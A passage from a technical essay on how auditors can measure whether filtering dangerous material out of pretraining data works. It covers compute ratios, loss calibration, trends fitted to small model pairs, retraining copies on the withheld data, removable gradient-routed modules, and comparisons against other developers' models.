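Exam scores barely distinguish two models once both are near chance, but loss still can, so the slowdown is useful at lower levels of knowledge than the exams are. For the same reason, going from a 30-fold to a 7,000-fold slowdown may make little practical difference on the exam.

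In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

### The ratio depends on what the control has read

Estimates of how much filtering does vary enormously between studies.

| Material removed | Largest filtered model | Source of the unfiltered curve | Compute ratio on that material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics in children's stories | 26 million parameters | Checkpoints from single runs | 0.78 |
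| Biology in Wikipedia | 254 million | Four finished models | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Medicine, by document | 1.8 billion | Series of finished models | About 0.03 |
| Medicine, by token removal | 1.8 billion | Series of finished models | About 0.00014 |

The children's stories come from Roland and colleagues, who withheld topics such as alien encounters. The ratio is high because a model can learn most of what it needs to predict a story about aliens from stories about other things. Model size also contributes to the differences, since filtering tends to have a larger effect in larger models.

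The ratio also depends on the control's training data. A control trained on more medical text learns medicine sooner, so it reaches the filtered model's loss with less compute. This makes the ratio smaller even though the filtered model is no worse at medicine. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia data, whereas virology made up 0.25% in Roland and colleagues' larger experiments. An auditor comparing two developers' ratios needs to know this share for each control.

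Shilov and colleagues also tried a unit that avoids this problem. They trained ordinary models on all the retained data plus increasing amounts of text from the target domain, which was Spanish versions of children's stories. This let them convert any loss into the number of Spanish tokens that an ordinary model would need to reach it. For example, using their method, they trained one model on data that included 144 million Spanish tokens not labelled as Spanish, but it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. This unit is easier to explain to a regulator than a compute ratio, but each amount of Spanish text requires another training run on all the retained data.

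The meaning of a ratio also depends on the size of the training run. An unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute of a very large run may still have learned a dangerous amount, so the auditor should test what the matching unfiltered model can do.

### When loss gives the wrong impression

Two models with the same loss may not have learned the same things. An unfiltered model at 1% of its training is bad at everything, including grammar, while a filtered model that has finished training writes fluently. If both have a loss of 3.0 on text about locks, the filtered model is probably better at the ordinary words and worse at the lock-picking terms. Roland and colleagues found a similar pattern in sentences they picked as illustrations, where filtering hardly changed the loss on ordinary words but raised it on specialist terms such as "fission" and "latency". A compute ratio can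 therefore understate how little the filtered model has learned about the filtered topic.

Rare words can cause the opposite error. A filter that removes every document about lock-picking also removes nearly every use of the field's specialist terms. Training lowers the probability of tokens that never come next, so these terms become very improbable in every context. The model then has a high loss whenever one appears, whether or not it understands the rest of the sentence.

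Suppose 20 lock-picking terms each make up one in 1,000 tokens of text about locks, and Model F gives each a probability of one in a million. The loss on each appearance is then ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. A model that predicted each term at its actual frequency, but had learned nothing else about locks, would have a loss of only 6.9 nats. Since the terms make up 2% of the text, correcting their probabilities would lower Model F's average loss by about 0.12 nats, after allowing for the slightly lower probability of all other words. In the worked example, this lowers the loss from 2.7 to 2.58 and the slowdown from 9-fold to under 3-fold.

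Shilov and colleagues correct for this with a calibration step. After training, they add one adjustable number to each token's logit (the score the model converts into a probability) and fit these 50,257 numbers to text from both the target and retained domains. Each number is the same in every context, so it can correct how often the model predicts a word overall but can't improve its predictions of where the word appears. High loss after calibration is therefore better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge than high loss before it.

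They fit the numbers by minimising the loss on the target domain plus 100 times the loss on the retained domain, so that the correction doesn't damage general performance. This is probably too cautious for an audit. If the 20 lock-picking terms never appeared in the retained text, the calibration would raise their probability only to about one in 100,000, and would remove about 0.05 of the 0.12 nats. An auditor can fit the numbers to the target domain alone, since nobody needs to use the calibrated copy for anything else. The control should go through the same procedure, and the fitting and testing should use separate text.

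Shilov and colleagues also looked at the loss on each token after calibration, to see whether a few extreme values caused the high average on biology. With their own method, the increase was spread over many tokens. An auditor can run the same check on a filtered model.

Rathi and Radford's appendix on the slowdown calculation doesn't mention calibration, and token removal seems especially likely to make medical words improbable. Their 7,000-fold figure may be too high for this reason as well. The problem affects their exam results much less, because a model that answers with a letter never has to produce a medical word.

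## Using smaller pairs of models to predict the difference at full size

All the comparisons so far need at least one unfiltered model as large as the filtered one. For the largest models this is very expensive.

Each of O'Brien and colleagues' runs took 3.14 × 10²² operations, or about 15,600 hours on a single H100 chip. At $4 an hour, the rental price that Maiwald and colleagues assume, that is about $63,000. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 50 million chip-hours and cost $200 million. The real cost is probably higher, because O'Brien and colleagues count about 8.3 operations per parameter per token, including calculations their software repeats to save memory, while the usual count is six. By the usual count, the larger run would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $280 million.

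Some of the best current models need less than this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations. AI companies usually keep this number secret for competitive reasons, so an auditor may have to ask for it to estimate what a control would cost. Even at 10²⁵ operations, the developer would spend $20 million or more on a model it doesn't want to release.

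### Fitting a trend to small pairs

To save compute, the auditor can train filtered and unfiltered models at several small sizes. Each pair should use the same filter, the same mix of text and the same number of tokens per parameter as the full-size run. The difference between the two models in a pair is the filter's effect at that size. The auditor then fits a trend to these differences and extends it to the size of the audited model.

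Suppose the lock-picking company trains pairs of models at 1/256, 1/64 and 1/16 of Model F's size, and the filter raises the loss on text about locks by 0.08, 0.11 and 0.14 nats. The gap grows by 0.03 nats with each fourfold increase in size. Model F is two more fourfold increases away, so the predicted gap is 0.20 nats. Since Model F's loss on this text is 2.7, an unfiltered model of the same size should have a loss of about 2.5. If compute grows with the square of size, the six small models together need about 0.8% as much compute as one full-size control. If that control takes 10²⁶ operations and costs $200 million, the small models cost less than $2 million in total.

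The auditor can check half of this prediction without training another model, because the full-size filtered model, Model F, already exists. Extending the trend from the three small filtered models should give a loss of about 2.7. If Model F's actual loss is 2.55, either the trend doesn't continue to this size or Model F learned about locks in some way that the small models didn't. A match is reassuring, but the unfiltered models could still depart from their trend.

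Small controls are also safer to make. They train on the same kind of dangerous documents as a full-size control, but a model a sixteenth of the size can presumably do much less with them.

### Testing the method on protein models

Maiwald and colleagues' protein models allow a direct test of this method because they include a fairly large pair as well as small ones. They use the design of ESM-2, an existing family of protein models, and have 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million or 3 billion parameters. Each model is trained to predict hidden amino acids in a protein from the ones it can see.

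The unfiltered data contained about 49.5 million protein sequences. Maiwald and colleagues applied four filters to it, each removing everything the narrower ones do. The narrowest removes virus families that infect humans (0.11% of the sequences). The next removes all virus families that infect organisms with complex cells (0.26%), and the third removes all viruses (0.88%). The broadest also removes proteins from other organisms that resemble viral ones (4.8% in total). At 3 billion parameters, they trained models only on the unfiltered data and on the data left by the two broadest filters.

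Every model in the series trained on the same number of tokens, so the series shows the effect of model size at a fixed amount of training. Developers usually train larger models on more data, so an auditor shouldn't assume the same trend would apply to those models.

The table shows the effect of removing all viruses. The mutation score is the rank correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements of how mutations affect a protein, averaged over 31 experiments on viral proteins. A score of 1 means the model ranked every mutation correctly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than random.

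| Parameters | Increase in loss on viral proteins (nats) | Change in viral mutation score | Further increase in loss with the broadest filter (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.0007 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.086 |

From the smallest to the largest size, the unfiltered model's viral mutation score rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On other proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones (95% interval 96% to 103%). The filter's effect also grew with model size on a third test, which measures how well a model's internal activity reveals which parts of a folded protein touch. Filtering lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8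 at 3 billion.

Suppose an auditor had only the four smaller pairs. A straight line fitted to their results against the logarithm of size predicts that, at 3 billion parameters, the filter will raise the loss by 0.16 nats and lower the mutation score by 0.08. The measured changes were 0.173 and 0.124, so the prediction for loss is close, but the predicted drop in mutation score is only about two thirds of the measured drop. Some of that error could be chance, since the measured drop comes from 31 experiments and has a standard error of about 0.03. A line fitted to only the three smallest pairs predicts a drop of about 0.04, less than a third of the measured one.

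A line through only the 150-million and 650-million pairs does much better, predicting 0.18 nats and a drop of 0.12. But an auditor would have had to choose that line before seeing the result, and the choice matters more the further the line extends. At 100 billion parameters, the line through four pairs predicts a drop of 0.13 in the mutation score, while the line through two predicts 0.24. The auditor should have the developer write down how it will fit the trend before training the largest pair, and then use that pair to test the prediction.

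Small pairs can also mislead a developer who is choosing between filters. At 8 million and 35 million parameters, the broadest filter had almost exactly the same effect on viral loss as the filter that removed only viruses. At 3 billion, its effect was 1.5 times as large as the virus-only filter's. A developer who had tested only the smallest models would have seen no reason to use the broadest filter.

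Each of these models comes from a single training run. If the seed-noise threshold of about 0.023 nats from the 300-million-parameter text models applies here, the loss gaps at the two smallest sizes could be noise. The gaps at 150 million parameters and above are well over that threshold.

### What an average can hide

Most of the filter's effect on the protein models came from one virus family, the Retroviridae, which includes HIV. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this family accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss among families with at least 20 test sequences. The mutation score fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus experiments, which accounted for about half of the total drop across all 31 experiments. It fell by only 0.018 on nine experiments from the family that includes influenza.

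The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses better than any other viral family, so there was more learning for the filter to prevent. More generally, at the two largest sizes, filtering tended to worsen predictions most for the families that the unfiltered model predicted best.

The viruses that dominate the average may not be the ones that matter most for safety. At 650 million parameters, removing all viruses raised the loss by 0.361 nats on human viruses that are not on biosecurity control lists, but by only 0.070 nats on listed viruses other than influenza A, and by 0.008 nats on influenza A. A trend fitted to the average would mostly describe how the models learn about retroviruses. An auditor worried about the listed viruses should fit a separate trend to them, even though it will be noisier.

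### The effect also grows in text models

Roland and colleagues trained text models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on roughly proportional amounts of text, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp from the training data but kept virology. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close to them on virology and general text. At 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, the researchers trained only one model of each kind.

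In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford also found that filtering has a larger effect in larger models, after removing medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Three studies, on different subjects and two kinds of data, have therefore found this pattern. An auditor who takes the results from small pairs at face value will tend to underestimate the effect at full size. Even a trend fitted to those results can underestimate it, as happened for viral mutations.

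Some of the growth in the two text studies may come from how they measure the gap. Both convert the gap in loss into training compute, and the same gap in loss corresponds to a larger slowdown in a larger run. On the lock-picking company's curve, a gap of 0.2 nats is a 9-fold slowdown at the company's own scale, but would be 50-fold in a run with 100 times the compute. The protein results don't have this problem, because the gap grew in both nats and mutation scores.

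Roland and colleagues speculate that the effect grows because small models are still learning things they could learn from any text. A small model trained on lock-picking documents mostly learns grammar and common words, which it could learn just as well from recipes. A large model has already learned most of that, so more of what it gains from the documents is specific to locks. Filtering them out therefore affects the small model very little and the large model a lot. The protein results fit this explanation, since the filtered and unfiltered models were almost equally good at the smallest size and the unfiltered ones improved faster as size increased. But none of the three studies tests the explanation directly.

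If this is right, a clear gap in small pairs is fairly good evidence that there would be one at full size. Finding no gap is much weaker evidence that the filter does nothing, because the models may be too small to have learned the subject.

The filtered protein models also improved with size, so a larger filtered model does not necessarily know less than a smaller one. A developer could truthfully report that its filter becomes more effective with size even though each new filtered model knows more about the target domain than the last.

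An imperfect filter also lets more unwanted documents into larger runs. If it misses 1% of them, a run on 100 times as much text will include about 100 times as many. Roland and colleagues withheld whole collections of documents, and Maiwald and colleagues removed sequences according to a database of species, so neither study provides much evidence about the effect of missed documents. Rathi and Radford used classifiers that make mistakes, and the filter's effect still grew with model size up to 1.8 billion parameters. Whether it keeps growing in much larger runs will probably depend on how much the filter misses.

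### Tests that are too hard for the small models

Small pairs are useless if their unfiltered models do no better than guessing on the test. Suppose an unfiltered model with 50 million parameters gets 25% on four-option questions about locks, which is what guessing would give. The filtered model will also get about 25%, so the gap is about zero. If the same thing happens at 100 million and 200 million parameters, extending the trend gives no gap at any size, whether the filter was perfect or removed nothing.

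Rathi and Radford ran into this problem when they tried giving medical exams to their smaller models. The unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether filtering had done anything, so they report exam results only for the 1.8-billion-parameter models. Even at that size, early models trained on ordinary web text did poorly, and Rathi and Radford had to switch to a collection of educational web pages, which contains more biomedical text.

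An auditor should therefore check the small controls' scores before looking at the gap, and leave out any size at which the control scores near chance. If only one pair remains, there is no trend to extend. Tests other than multiple-choice exams can also be insensitive at small sizes. The viral mutation scores barely differed between filtered and unfiltered models below 650 million parameters, although the difference in loss was already clear at 150 million.

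Loss is usually the better measure for small models, since it can improve long before a model gives right answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But an auditor can't tell from a predicted loss of 2.5 how many exam questions the missing control would answer correctly. To convert loss into a score, the auditor needs other models that score above chance, and has to assume that the relationship between loss and score is the same for the control.

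Easier tests can also help. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) used ten relatively easy benchmarks to compare data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. They estimate that better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The scores were still noisy, so they ran several seeds. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the results don't show whether the same data choices would matter as much in a frontier model. An easy test may also cover only the harmless basics of a subject, which is a problem when studying filtering.

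### What can break the prediction

The published trends stop far below the size of frontier models. Roland and colleagues' 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10²¹ operations, and a run of 10²⁶ would be about 33,000 times larger. The range from their smallest model to their largest is only about 10,000-fold, so extending their trend to 10²⁶ would mean extrapolating over a wider range than they measured. A very large model might also work out more of the withheld subject from related text, and the gap could then stop growing or even shrink. Roland and colleagues say they have not verified that their trends continue at frontier scale.

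A developer can reduce this problem by training its own pairs at sizes closer to the audited model, as in the lock-picking example, where the largest pair was one sixteenth of Model F's size. Those pairs would be better evidence than a published trend from much smaller models with a different filter.

The prediction can also fail if the full-size model learned in ways that the small pairs did not. One example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the predictions of another, usually larger, model (the teacher). If the teacher was trained on unfiltered data, the full-size model could learn some of the target domain from it. Small pairs trained without the teacher would then overstate the filter's effect at full size. The developer should use the same teacher for the small pairs and tell the auditor what data it was trained on.

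Synthetic data, meaning text written by an AI model, carries a similar risk. The model that writes it may know the target domain, and a filter designed for human writing may not recognise that material in the model's output. O'Brien and colleagues warn that their classifier might do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because nearly all their original labelled documents were scientific papers. They added versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles to make it more reliable. If the full-size run used a lot of synthetic text, the small pairs should use the same share of it, screened with the same filter.

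Reinforcement learning is harder to reproduce in small models. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks such as solving science problems or writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect this stage at all, so a trend in that loss can't show what the stage adds. Practice at reasoning might narrow the gap between the two models by helping the filtered one work out things it never read, or widen it by helping the unfiltered one make better use of what it did read. Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether later training would strengthen or weaken the separation between subjects in their models. Repeating reinforcement learning on the small pairs may not answer this, since a model too small to solve any of the practice problems gets no rewards to learn from.

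## Adding the withheld data later, or keeping it in a removable part of the model

Pairs of small models can only predict how a full-size control would score. A developer can also make a full-size control that knows the subject, for far less than the cost of a second training run. One way is to train a copy of the filtered model on the withheld data. Another is to train the model from the start to store the subject in a separate set of parameters that the developer can switch off.

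### Training a copy on the withheld data

Suppose the lock-picking company copies Model F and trains the copy on the 40,000 documents about locks that it had removed. Training only on these documents tends to make a model worse at other things, so the company mixes in four retained documents for each one. The extra training covers 200,000 documents, or 2% of the original ten million. If a full control would cost $200 million, the extra training would cost about $4 million.

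The company should start from the checkpoint at the end of pretraining, add the withheld data, and then repeat the later stages that teach the model to follow instructions and refuse requests. If it starts from the released model instead, the extra training may weaken the copy's ability to follow instructions. The copy could then do worse on the test for reasons unrelated to locks.

### How close the copy comes to a control

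Roland and colleagues tested adding the withheld data later in text models. They trained models on general text, then made a copy for each of four specialist subjects and trained it on that subject mixed with general text. For comparison, they trained other models with the subject text included from the start. For the 800-million-parameter models, each subject had about 40 million tokens and the general text had 16 billion. With four batches of general text for every specialist batch, each copy needed extra training equal to about 1.2% of a full run. The copies ended up close to the models whose training included the subject from the start.

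They also tried freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones, called an adapter, which takes less compute. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, models with a virology adapter did about as well on virology as models trained on the virology papers from the start. In a single run at 200 million parameters, the adapters reached a compute ratio of 0.90 on the added subjects, where a full control would score 1. On the lock-picking company's curve, that shortfall is 0.008 nats, well within seed noise.

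These conditions were favourable because each subject made up only 0.25% of the data. Roland and colleagues warn that the results may diverge if the share is larger or the models read the same text several times. An adapter may also be too small to hold a large subject, and performance generally fell when several adapters were active at once. If the withheld data covers several subjects, the developer should probably train all the parameters of one copy of the model on all of that data.

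Maiwald and colleagues retrained their filtered protein models on the viral sequences they had removed. At 3 billion parameters, matching the unfiltered model's loss took 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ operations, which they price at $47 to $79. By the same calculation, a second full training run would cost about $19,000.

They then checked whether the retrained model would also respond to new training as the unfiltered one did. They gave the retrained, unfiltered and filtered models the same further training on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral experiments left out of that training, the retrained model was within 0.001 of the unfiltered model in rank correlation, while the filtered model was 0.063 below the unfiltered one. When the further training covered only non-viral proteins, the retrained model was still within 0.003 of the unfiltered model, and the filtered model was 0.091 below it.

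This is better evidence than a matching score alone, because it shows that the copy also learned like a control. Some of the closeness must be luck, since two unfiltered models with different seeds would probably differ by more than 0.001. The retrained and unfiltered models' scores also differed more on individual experiments than on average, by as much as 0.136.

The retrained copy was a poorer substitute on non-viral proteins, the retained domain. At 650 million parameters, retraining raised the loss on these proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, whereas filtering had changed it by no more than 0.008. An auditor who used the copy as a control would therefore conclude that filtering had made the model better at non-viral proteins. The largest increase also exceeds the 0.02-nat margin that Maiwald and colleagues used in their equivalence test.

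The copy can help estimate the ceiling on the target domain, but the auditor shouldn't use it to judge how the filter affected everything else. Mixing in retained data should reduce the damage, which the auditor can check by testing whether the copy still matches the original filtered model on the retained domain.

### Deciding when to stop

Maiwald and colleagues count a model as recovered once it reaches the unfiltered model's score. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford also retrained their filtered models until they matched an unfiltered one, and chose the learning rate that got there in the fewest steps. Both studies therefore relied on the kind of control that a stand-in is meant to replace, and an auditor who needs a stand-in doesn't have one. The protein result shows that a copy can closely match a control, but not that anyone could have found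 the right stopping point without that control.

Even with a control, there may be no single right point to stop training the copy. In the 650-million-parameter protein models, matching the control on viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses took 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Viruses on biosecurity control lists, other than influenza A, took 1.2 to 1.7 × 10¹⁸, and influenza A took at most 0.6 × 10¹⁸. A copy that has just matched the control on the listed viruses is still behind on those that infect bacteria, and by the time it catches up on them, it may perform better than the control on the listed viruses.

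Without a control, the simplest rule is to train the copy on as many tokens of withheld data as an unfiltered run would have included. For Model F, that is one pass through the 40,000 documents. An auditor can write this amount down in advance and check it afterwards. Roland and colleagues roughly followed this rule when they trained all the parameters of the 800-million-parameter copies described above, and the results were close to the controls.

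In other studies, training the filtered model on as much withheld data as the unfiltered model had seen would have been too much. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered Wikipedia model was trained on at least 137 million tokens of biology, but a filtered model matched its biology loss after 85 million. The unfiltered protein models were trained on about 2.8 billion tokens of viral proteins, assuming these are of average length, and the filtered ones caught up within 1.4 billion.

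One likely reason is that a control trains on some of its lock-picking documents early, when it has too little general knowledge to learn much from them, and later forgets part of what it learned. The copy already has that general knowledge when it trains on the documents, and the auditor tests it right afterward. The equal-dose rule will therefore tend to set the ceiling too high and make the filter look more effective than it is.

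The copy can also learn too little compared with a control. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model may learn less from material introduced after pretraining than from the same material during pretraining. A learning rate that is too low would have the same effect.

Rathi and Radford have some evidence on timing, but they tested the opposite order, in which models learned from medical text early in training and not later. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. They infer from this that a developer could add withheld material back fairly efficiently.

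That is plausible, and it fits how quickly the filtered models caught up in the other studies. But no model in this experiment was trained on the medical text only at the end. The experiment also can't separate timing from amount, because a model that gets medical text only for the first 40% of training gets it early and gets less of it. The experiment shows that training on part of the text can have a large effect, but an auditor can't use it to work out how much text to add late in training.

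Another rule is to keep training the copy until its loss on held-out text about locks stops falling. By then, it has learned roughly as much as it can from the withheld data. A control would usually have learned less, because it would have read most of the documents only once. This rule therefore probably overstates the ceiling more than an equal dose does.

The plateau can also come too early. Roland and colleagues trained filtered models on about 0.5 million tokens from each missing subject, made up to 200 passes through them, and kept the version with the lowest held-out loss. In the larger models, this recovered little of the missing knowledge, because the models ran out of useful text before they reached the level of a control. A learning rate that falls to zero will also flatten the curve, even if the model could still learn more.

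I would ask the developer for the copy's score both after an equal dose and at the plateau. Suppose the copy of Model F scores 68% and then 74%. Model F itself scores 34%, which is 34 to 40 points lower, so the choice of stopping rule barely affects the conclusion. If the copy scored 38% and then 60%, the auditor could say that a model of this size can learn the subject, but not how much the filter had kept Model F from learning. The developer should commit to the learning rate, the data mix and both stopping rules before training the copy.

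To help choose the dose, the developer can train a small control and a small filtered model, retrain the filtered one until it matches the control, and record what share of an equal dose this took. The developer then stops retraining the full-size copy at the same share. However, the share may change with model size. In the protein models, catching up on bacterial and unclassified viruses took two to four times as many tokens at 650 million parameters as at 150 million, although both sizes had the same amount of pretraining. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in text models, with larger models needing a smaller share of their pretraining compute. The developer should therefore use pairs of several sizes to see whether the share rises or falls with size.

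An auditor who only wants to know whether the test can detect the knowledge doesn't need this precision, because a copy that has learned too much is still a good positive control.

A model given the withheld data later is also as dangerous as a full control. Leaving the most dangerous part of that data out of the retraining may limit this. When Maiwald and colleagues left out the retroviruses, the protein models still caught up on the other families with a similar amount of retraining. A developer might therefore still be able to estimate the ceiling for the rest of the withheld data, although the ceiling for the omitted part would remain unknown.

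### Keeping the subject in a removable part

Each batch changes a model's parameters according to a gradient. In ordinary training, every batch can change every parameter, so what a model learns about locks ends up spread throughout it. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, limits which parameters a batch can change based on the batch's subject. If the lock-picking documents mainly change one small group of parameters, the developer can later set that group to zero and keep the rest.

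Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. For their Wikipedia model with 254 million parameters, they did the following:

1. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology. This was one of the 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units, which process each word further.
2. They labelled the biology articles as biology and a random 10% of the other articles as not biology. They left the remaining 90% unlabelled.
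3. When the model trained on biology, it used all its parameters to make predictions, but only the reserved ones changed.
4. When it trained on articles labelled as not biology, they switched the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
5. On unlabelled articles, the model trained normally.
6. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

Before the last step, the developer has a model with the subject switched on, and afterwards one with it switched off.

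Roland and colleagues add new parts to the model instead of reserving existing ones. Each layer gets a small module for each specialist subject, about a tenth the size of the layer's main block of hidden units. On a specialist batch, the main model and the subject's module make the predictions together. The module always learns from the batch, but in the experiments on specialist papers and code, the main model learned from it only half the time. On general text, the training program sometimes switches on a random module so that the main model learns to work with or without one. The developer can then switch on the modules for any combination of subjects.

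The table compares these methods with training separate models. It gives compute ratios on the specialist subject, so higher numbers mean more knowledge.

| Method and subject | Switched on | Switched off | Separate model with the subject | Separate model without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking, standard settings (biology) | 0.15 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Gradient masking, looser settings (biology) | 0.70 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
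| Modules (topics in children's stories) | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Modules, several subjects in each update (four specialist subjects) | 1.11 | 0.69 | 1.00 | Not reported |
| Modules, one subject in each update (four specialist subjects) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.00 | Not reported |

With the standard settings, gradient masking removed biology very well but also made the model bad at learning it. Even with the reserved parameters on, the model scored only as well on biology as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute. An auditor who used that score as the ceiling would set it much too low.

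Shilov and colleagues got a better result by reserving 256 hidden units and letting training on biology articles change some of the shared parameters. The model then had much more biology knowledge with the reserved units switched on. But it also had much more with them switched off, and more than an ordinary filtered model has. A developer therefore has to choose between a good reference model and thorough removal.

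The modules came closer to separate models, but the last two rows of the table, from single runs at 200 million parameters, show how much this depends on the training setup. When each update used only one subject, switching a module on made almost no difference. In most of their larger experiments, Roland and colleagues made up for this by training the modules on their subjects three or four times as often, which brought the results close to those of separately filtered models. They had filtered models to compare with, so a developer without any would first have to tune this frequency on small models.

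### What it costs

Gradient masking makes training on general knowledge slightly less efficient. Shilov and colleagues calculated the penalty as 5% by one method and 6% by another. On a $200 million run, 6% is $12 million, which is more than the $4 million cost of retraining a copy of Model F but far less than the cost of a second run. The penalty was larger on subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry. On those subjects, the model with its removable part switched off did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 38% less compute.

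Roland and colleagues slightly shortened the training of their model with removable modules so that the whole run took no more compute than an ordinary one. They report a five-fold reduction in compute compared with data filtering, but this assumes a developer who wants five versions of a model, one with general knowledge only and four with one specialist subject each. An auditor needs only one version with the subject and one without, so the method would use about half the compute of training a filtered model and a control. They also say that using the method in a commercial model would take significant engineering work.

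### What the switched-on model can prove

If the developer kept the withheld data in a removable part of the audited model, the auditor can compare the model before and after removing that part, as with unlearning. One advantage over using a control model is that both versions come from the same training run, so the difference between them contains no seed noise.

But the difference shows what the removable part contributes, which may differ from what an ordinary model would have learned from the same documents. The main model may also depend on the removable part for other things. In one experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues kept a module switched on for all the general text, and the main model's compute ratio on general stories fell to 0.79 when they switched the modules off. An auditor should therefore check that switching the part off leaves scores on the retained domain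 almost unchanged.

The developer also can't claim that such a model never trained on the subject, only that most of what the model learned about it has been removed. With the modules, even the main model learned from about half of the specialist batches. If anyone can download the model, the auditor should confirm that the released file doesn't contain the removable part. Roland and colleagues could restore the knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model just by turning a module up from zero to full strength.

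The switched-on version of another model is much weaker evidence about a model that was simply filtered, such as Model F. Model F has no removable part to switch on, and the company can't add one now without training that part on the withheld data. Training a new full-size model with a removable part would cost about as much as training a control, and the control would be better evidence.

If the company already has such a model, of the same size and trained on the same documents, its switched-on version is still useful. A high score shows that the test can detect the knowledge and that a model of this size can learn it from these documents. A low score is hard to interpret, because the method itself may have limited what the model learned.

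The switched-off version can't show that Model F lacks knowledge of locks. Model F's filter may have missed documents that taught it about locks, and gradient routing handles unlabelled documents better than filtering does. The switched-off version could therefore have less knowledge of locks than Model F, even though the company marked the same documents for removal in both cases.

A developer who wants this kind of evidence has to choose the design before training starts. The developer can still retrain a copy afterwards if they have kept the withheld data.

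## Comparing with models from other developers

Every method described so far needs the developer's data or cooperation. An auditor who has neither usually uses a public model of similar size from a developer that did not filter out the subject. The auditor gives both models the same test and treats the public model's score as a rough ceiling. The auditor only has to run the tests, and nobody has to train a new model on dangerous documents.

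Suppose a rival of the lock-picking company has a model of Model F's size that scores 80% on the lock questions. Model F scores 34%, so the filter seems to have lowered its score by 46 points. If a proper control would have scored 71%, the filter's real effect is 37 points. The other nine points come from everything else the two companies did differently.

### What differs besides the filter

Models from different developers often differ most in how much training they received. Two models with seven billion parameters can differ tenfold or more in training tokens, and a model's name usually gives the parameter count but not the token count. An auditor who matches models by name may therefore compare a lightly trained model with a heavily trained one.

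Matching compute is better, but it doesn't account for the choice of training text. A developer that includes more scientific papers gets a model that knows more about viruses for the same compute. Training data has also improved over time, 12-fold by Patel and Han's estimate, so an old model with the same compute would probably set the ceiling too low.

Later training on exam questions may raise the score, and refusal training lowers it if the model declines to answer. The other developer may also have trained its model on the test itself. An auditor can largely rule this out by choosing a model whose training data ends before the test was public, or by writing new questions.

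The other developer may also have used a filter. Maiwald and colleagues cite the technical reports on Llama 3 and Gemma 3, two widely used families of open models, as examples of filtering in production models. O'Brien and colleagues note that the leading developers who mention such filters don't say precisely what or how much they removed. If the reference model lacks some of the same knowledge, the ceiling is too low and the audited filter looks weaker than it is.

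Unfiltered reference models are probably easier to find for specialised biology models than for chatbots. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 95% of frontier language models have some documented safeguards, compared with 1.4% of biological AI models that are not language models. However, many of the safeguards on language models screen inputs and outputs, which doesn't change what the model has learned.

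### How large the error can be

O'Brien and colleagues tested six outside models on the same biology questions as their own models. Because they also had a true control, their results show how wrong an auditor would be without one.

The table gives scores on two versions of WMDP-Bio, both designed to limit guessing tricks. The first shows the model all four choices at once. The second never shows them together, and the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. The weakly filtered model scored 33.87% on the first and 26.77% on the second. The "apparent effect" is how many points higher the reference model scored. The pretraining token counts for the outside models are their developers' approximate figures.

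| Reference model | Training tokens | Score, choices shown | Apparent effect | Score, choices not shown | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True control | 0.55 trillion | 43.20% | 9.3 | 36.34% | 9.6 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 4 trillion | 52.42% | 18.6 | 36.15% | 9.4 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 4 trillion | 53.69% | 19.8 | 38.10% | 11.3 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 4 trillion | 56.45% | 22.6 | 45.35% | 18.6 |
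| OLMo-2 7B | 4 trillion | 58.29% | 24.4 | 42.94% | 16.2 |
| Tülu-3 8B | 15 trillion | 61.41% | 27.5 | 49.81% | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 15 trillion | 64.63% | 30.8 | 46.28% | 19.5 |

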